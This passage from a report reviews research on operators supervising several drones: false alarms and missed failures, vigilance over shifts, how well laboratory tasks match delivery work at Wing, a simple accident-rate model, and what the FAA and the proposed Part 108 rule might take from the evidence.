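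McCarley and Wickens expect warnings about other aircraft to produce many false alarms, because missing a conflict is so dangerous and real conflicts are so rare. If ten of every 10,000 encounters are dangerous, a system that detects all ten and sounds in only 2 per cent of the harmless ones will give about 210 alerts, of which 200 are false. Pilots will therefore see false alarms regularly, much as participants do in experiments. Laboratory results on false alarms are a better guide to real operations than results on misses, because misses are likely to be far rarer at work than in experiments.

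Researchers could study whether operators miss rare failures by spreading the failures over many people. They could let 100 working pilots supervise normally for weeks and insert one simulated failure per pilot, instead of giving 20 participants five failures each. This would show how 100 pilots respond to a first failure when they have realistic expectations of how often failures occur. The study would require the cooperation of the pilots' employer and a way to keep the simulated failures from disrupting real flights.

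### Sessions and shifts

Even the longest experiments described so far were much shorter than a military drone pilot's shift. But a longer session isn't necessarily more realistic, and psychologists have long disputed whether the decline in attention they measure in the laboratory also occurs at work.

Robert Mackie in 1987, and Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler in 2015, noted that people who monitor for a living often get breaks, which may allow their attention to recover. Peter Hancock argued in 2013 that the decline is largely a product of the displays experimenters use, which bore people and give them little sense of control, and that displays in real workplaces need not do either. Joel Warm and colleagues had argued the opposite in 1996, saying that automation turns people from controllers of a system into monitors of it, which makes a decline more likely however good the display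 is.

Hancock's explanation fits the experiment in which a decline disappeared once participants could destroy the threats they detected. It is also a reason for concern about delivery work, because a pilot with two commands, watching a map on which nearly everything goes to plan, has little control and probably little to interest her. Hancock and Warm give different reasons to expect the same problem in this job.

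Breaks are a more practical reason to doubt the laboratory results, because a company can schedule them. Their drawback is that someone else has to take over the aircraft and work out what is happening. An experiment could compare two hours of continuous supervision with two hours that include a break and a handover, and introduce failures shortly before and after the handover.

The A26 project simulated whole shifts on a computer and found that varying the length of shifts, work periods and breaks had no significant effect on the supervisor's estimated workload. This is weak evidence that long shifts are harmless, because the model did not include any decline in the supervisor's performance over time. The simulation is also weak evidence about the effects of mind wandering, because the researchers assumed that a long episode would lower workload by 10 per cent and make each scan of the aircraft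 take 50 per cent longer. The project originally included an experiment with people, but the team dropped it in 2021 to do more modelling, partly because no suitable system was available.

ASSURE also reviewed another group's model of fatigue over a ten-hour shift, in which each person could supervise more vehicles if any supervisor could take any vehicle. But in an experiment with real people, supervisors who shared a pool of robots did worse than supervisors who had 12 robots each. Some robots in the pool were neglected because each person could assume that a colleague would deal with them. The model could not represent this kind of neglect, so planning shifts from it alone would be risky.

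The stakes are also lower in the laboratory. A student who misses a planted failure loses nothing, while a pilot who misses a real one might lose her job or see someone get hurt. This should make the pilot check more carefully. Even small prizes seemed to matter in the Illinois experiment with two aircraft.

But a pilot at work also has reasons not to intervene. Pausing deliveries costs the company money and annoys customers, and her manager may criticize her if she often pauses them without good reason. Students in a laboratory don't face these pressures. The seriousness of the real job could therefore make pilots better at noticing problems but slower to act on them, and a single detection score would combine the two effects.

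### The simulated task and the real job

Most of the experiments grew out of military work. In the papers ASSURE reviewed, the usual missions were surveillance, reconnaissance, search and the detection or classification of targets. Fifty-three papers included surveillance or visual search tasks, and 15 had participants release or deliver a payload. Only four dealt with take-off and landing. The review included 76 evaluations with people in simulators or usability tests and four field studies or demonstrations, none of which involved missions like those companies now have in mind.

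A delivery pilot's work has little in common with the ALOA weapon task:

| | ALOA weapon task | Delivery supervision at Wing |
|---|---|---|
| What the automation gives the operator | 60 recommendations in two hours | Flights that continue without asking her |
| Evidence she can check | A photograph of the tanks | Maps, crewed traffic and weather reports |
| What she can do | Authorise or refuse each strike | Pause further take-offs or order a landing |
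| What happens if she does nothing | The picture expires without a decision | Deliveries continue |

It makes sense to measure over-acceptance in the weapon task, because the operator has to respond to every recommendation. A delivery operator receives hardly any recommendations, so if she is complacent, it will be because she assumes all is well when nothing calls for her attention. Experiments on silent misses and unannounced changes are therefore closer to her job than those on agreement rates, although the displays and timing differ. The Wing pilots' slow response to a change in the weather suggests that the problem is real, although no automation had failed in that case.

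The ALOA tasks are much closer to the job of someone who checks an aid's classification of reconnaissance photographs, and the Wing evaluation has little relevance to that job. A statement that "drone operators" miss a certain share of errors is too vague to be right for both this person and an operator whose work is closer to the Wing evaluation.

ASSURE found that most of the simulators did not model how aircraft fly, and that their algorithms and displays had not been validated in the field. The exception was the study by Clare, Cummings and Repenning, which used planning software designed to run on board real vehicles. This makes the planner's behaviour more credible, but it doesn't make the results a better measure of over-acceptance.

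Adams and colleagues criticise most earlier experiments for being simplified and tightly controlled, and for relying too much on participants' opinions. Their own evaluation is more realistic, but it included no planted failures, so it is weaker evidence than the naval experiments about whether people notice failures. A study needs both a realistic job and known failures to measure complacency in operations, and none of the studies described so far has both.

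Real operations may also involve more people than the experiments do. The A26 team proposed two extra roles for a delivery control room. One supervisor would take over any aircraft with an unexpected problem, and a "Watch Supervisor" would look out for colleagues who had become distracted. Someone else might then catch a pilot's lapse before it did any harm. But the roles could also make lapses more common, if pilots came to rely on the Watch Supervisor as they rely on automation. Experiments that test one operator at a time can't show which effect would be larger.

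Any single ratio of aircraft to operators is also of limited use because jobs differ. DroneLife (2026) quotes Samantha Emerson, who leads work on this subject for NASA at the research company Aptima, as saying that the limits depend on the surrounding air traffic, the size of the area and the human's role.

### Missed errors and losses of safety

Few experiments measure safety. ASSURE found only five evaluations that did, using measures such as collision damage, loss of aircraft, time spent in an unsafe condition and entry into no-fly zones. Researchers more often recorded accuracy, response times or participants' opinions.

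A missed error is only one step on the way to an accident. Suppose an operator supervises *N* aircraft, each of which has λ failures per hour that need her help. She catches a share *d* of them in time, and each one that she misses has a probability *s* of causing harm. The expected number of harmful events per hour is

*N*λ(1 − *d*)*s*

If an operator supervises 30 aircraft that have one failure per 1,000 aircraft-hours, catches half of the failures, and each missed failure has a 1 per cent chance of doing harm, the expected rate is 0.00015 harmful events per hour, or one in about 6,700 hours of work. If the operator caught no failures, the rate would be one in about 3,300 hours. If the operator still caught half but the chance of harm rose to 10 per cent, it would be one in about 670 hours.

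In this example, weaker safeguards on the aircraft raise the accident rate more than a completely inattentive operator does. Of these quantities, the laboratory experiments try to measure only the detection rate, so their results alone can't give the accident rate. A missed battery warning can be harmless if the aircraft lands safely when its battery runs low, but there may be no similar safeguard against a missed error in the no-fly map.

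The formula also assumes that a failure does no harm once the operator catches it, but she may not be able to do much about it. Wing's "Pause" command does not stop aircraft already in the air, so noticing a fault in one of them helps only if landing it, or calling someone who can deal with it, is safer than letting it continue. Experimenters usually give participants a button that corrects the error, which makes noticing it more useful than it might be in flight.

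Complacency is only one reason that operators make poor decisions, so a company could eliminate it and still have many other problems to deal with. The A26 team listed 78 possible causes of decision errors in supervising drones. Eighteen involved automation. Four of those were failures of hardware or software, and the other 14 concerned people's trust in the automation or understanding of it. The team did not estimate how often each cause occurs, so these counts don't show what share of errors involves trust.

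Some laboratory results could still hold as tendencies in real operations, provided that nobody treats the numbers attached to them as operational rates.

| What could carry over | Figures that should stay in the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Operators overlook rare misses more often than false alarms | Detection rates of 34 and 67 per cent |
| Frequent false alarms make operators slower to act on genuine alerts | Detection of 42 per cent of failures by pilots busy with a target |
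| A poor aid can be worse than none when the operator has other tasks | A threshold of 65, 70 or 80 per cent reliability |
| One person can supervise more aircraft if each needs less attention | Limits of 5 or 12 aircraft |
| Tired operators don't always defer to an aid | A decline that begins after 45 minutes |

The finding that operators overlook events the automation misses is among the more likely to carry over. Real misses are probably rarer and less expected than those in the experiments, so operators should be at least as likely to overlook them. An additional display or alarm could remove the effect, but only by making the misses visible to the operator.

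The result about false alarms also has support outside the student experiments, since operators of NASA's ground station complained of nuisance alerts during real flights. The claim that more automation tends to make people worse at handling its failures is less secure because of the dispute over Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment.

The threshold for a useful aid is one figure that people should not quote out of context. McCarley and Wickens estimated that imperfect automation still helps when its reliability is above about 80 per cent, but warned that this was far from an absolute value. Later estimates were 70 and 65 per cent, so the figure fell by 15 percentage points as researchers changed the studies and methods, before anyone had tested it in a working control room.

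### What regulators have done with the research

Regulators have funded some of this research and collected much of the rest. The FAA, the US regulator, has an annotated bibliography of 76 articles on crew and staffing needs for drones and crewed aircraft. The bibliography's general finding is that staffing should depend on the needs of the operation. Oehlschlager (2021) summed up the intended process as "Research + Operations = Rules" in *Establish Recommendations for Pilot Certification Requirements for Multi-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*, a briefing on the A26 project.

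The research has not produced a safe ratio of people to drones that a regulator could write into a rule. The A26 literature review concluded that none of the earlier work supports a claim about such a ratio. The final report says the project raised further questions that the regulator would have to resolve before making substantial rules for one person supervising several aircraft. It also names the number of aircraft as a main driver of workload, but that finding comes from the same modelling program that later overestimated the workload of Wing's pilots.

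This evidence could most obviously influence the proposed Part 108 rule for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. Ryan reports that the final version had been under review at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs since 10 July 2026 and was due by 7 December. In January, the regulator had reopened public comments on the equipment that makes aircraft electronically visible to each other and on who must give way. A later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found gaps in the planning for communications and collision avoidance.

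These disputes are about how aircraft avoid one another, but they also affect the operator's job. The proposal would require some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. An operator can't see these aircraft on a display that depends on broadcasts, however carefully she watches. If a drone came close to one of these aircraft, an investigator who checked only whether the operator had responded could mistake missing information for complacency.

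The experiments could support a rule other than a fixed ratio of aircraft to operators. A regulator could require a company to insert simulated failures during normal supervision and report how many its operators catch, how quickly they respond and what happens when they miss one. The company would be testing its own operators on their usual displays and shifts, which would remove most of the need to extrapolate from students. It would still have to insert the failures rarely enough that operators did not come to expect them.
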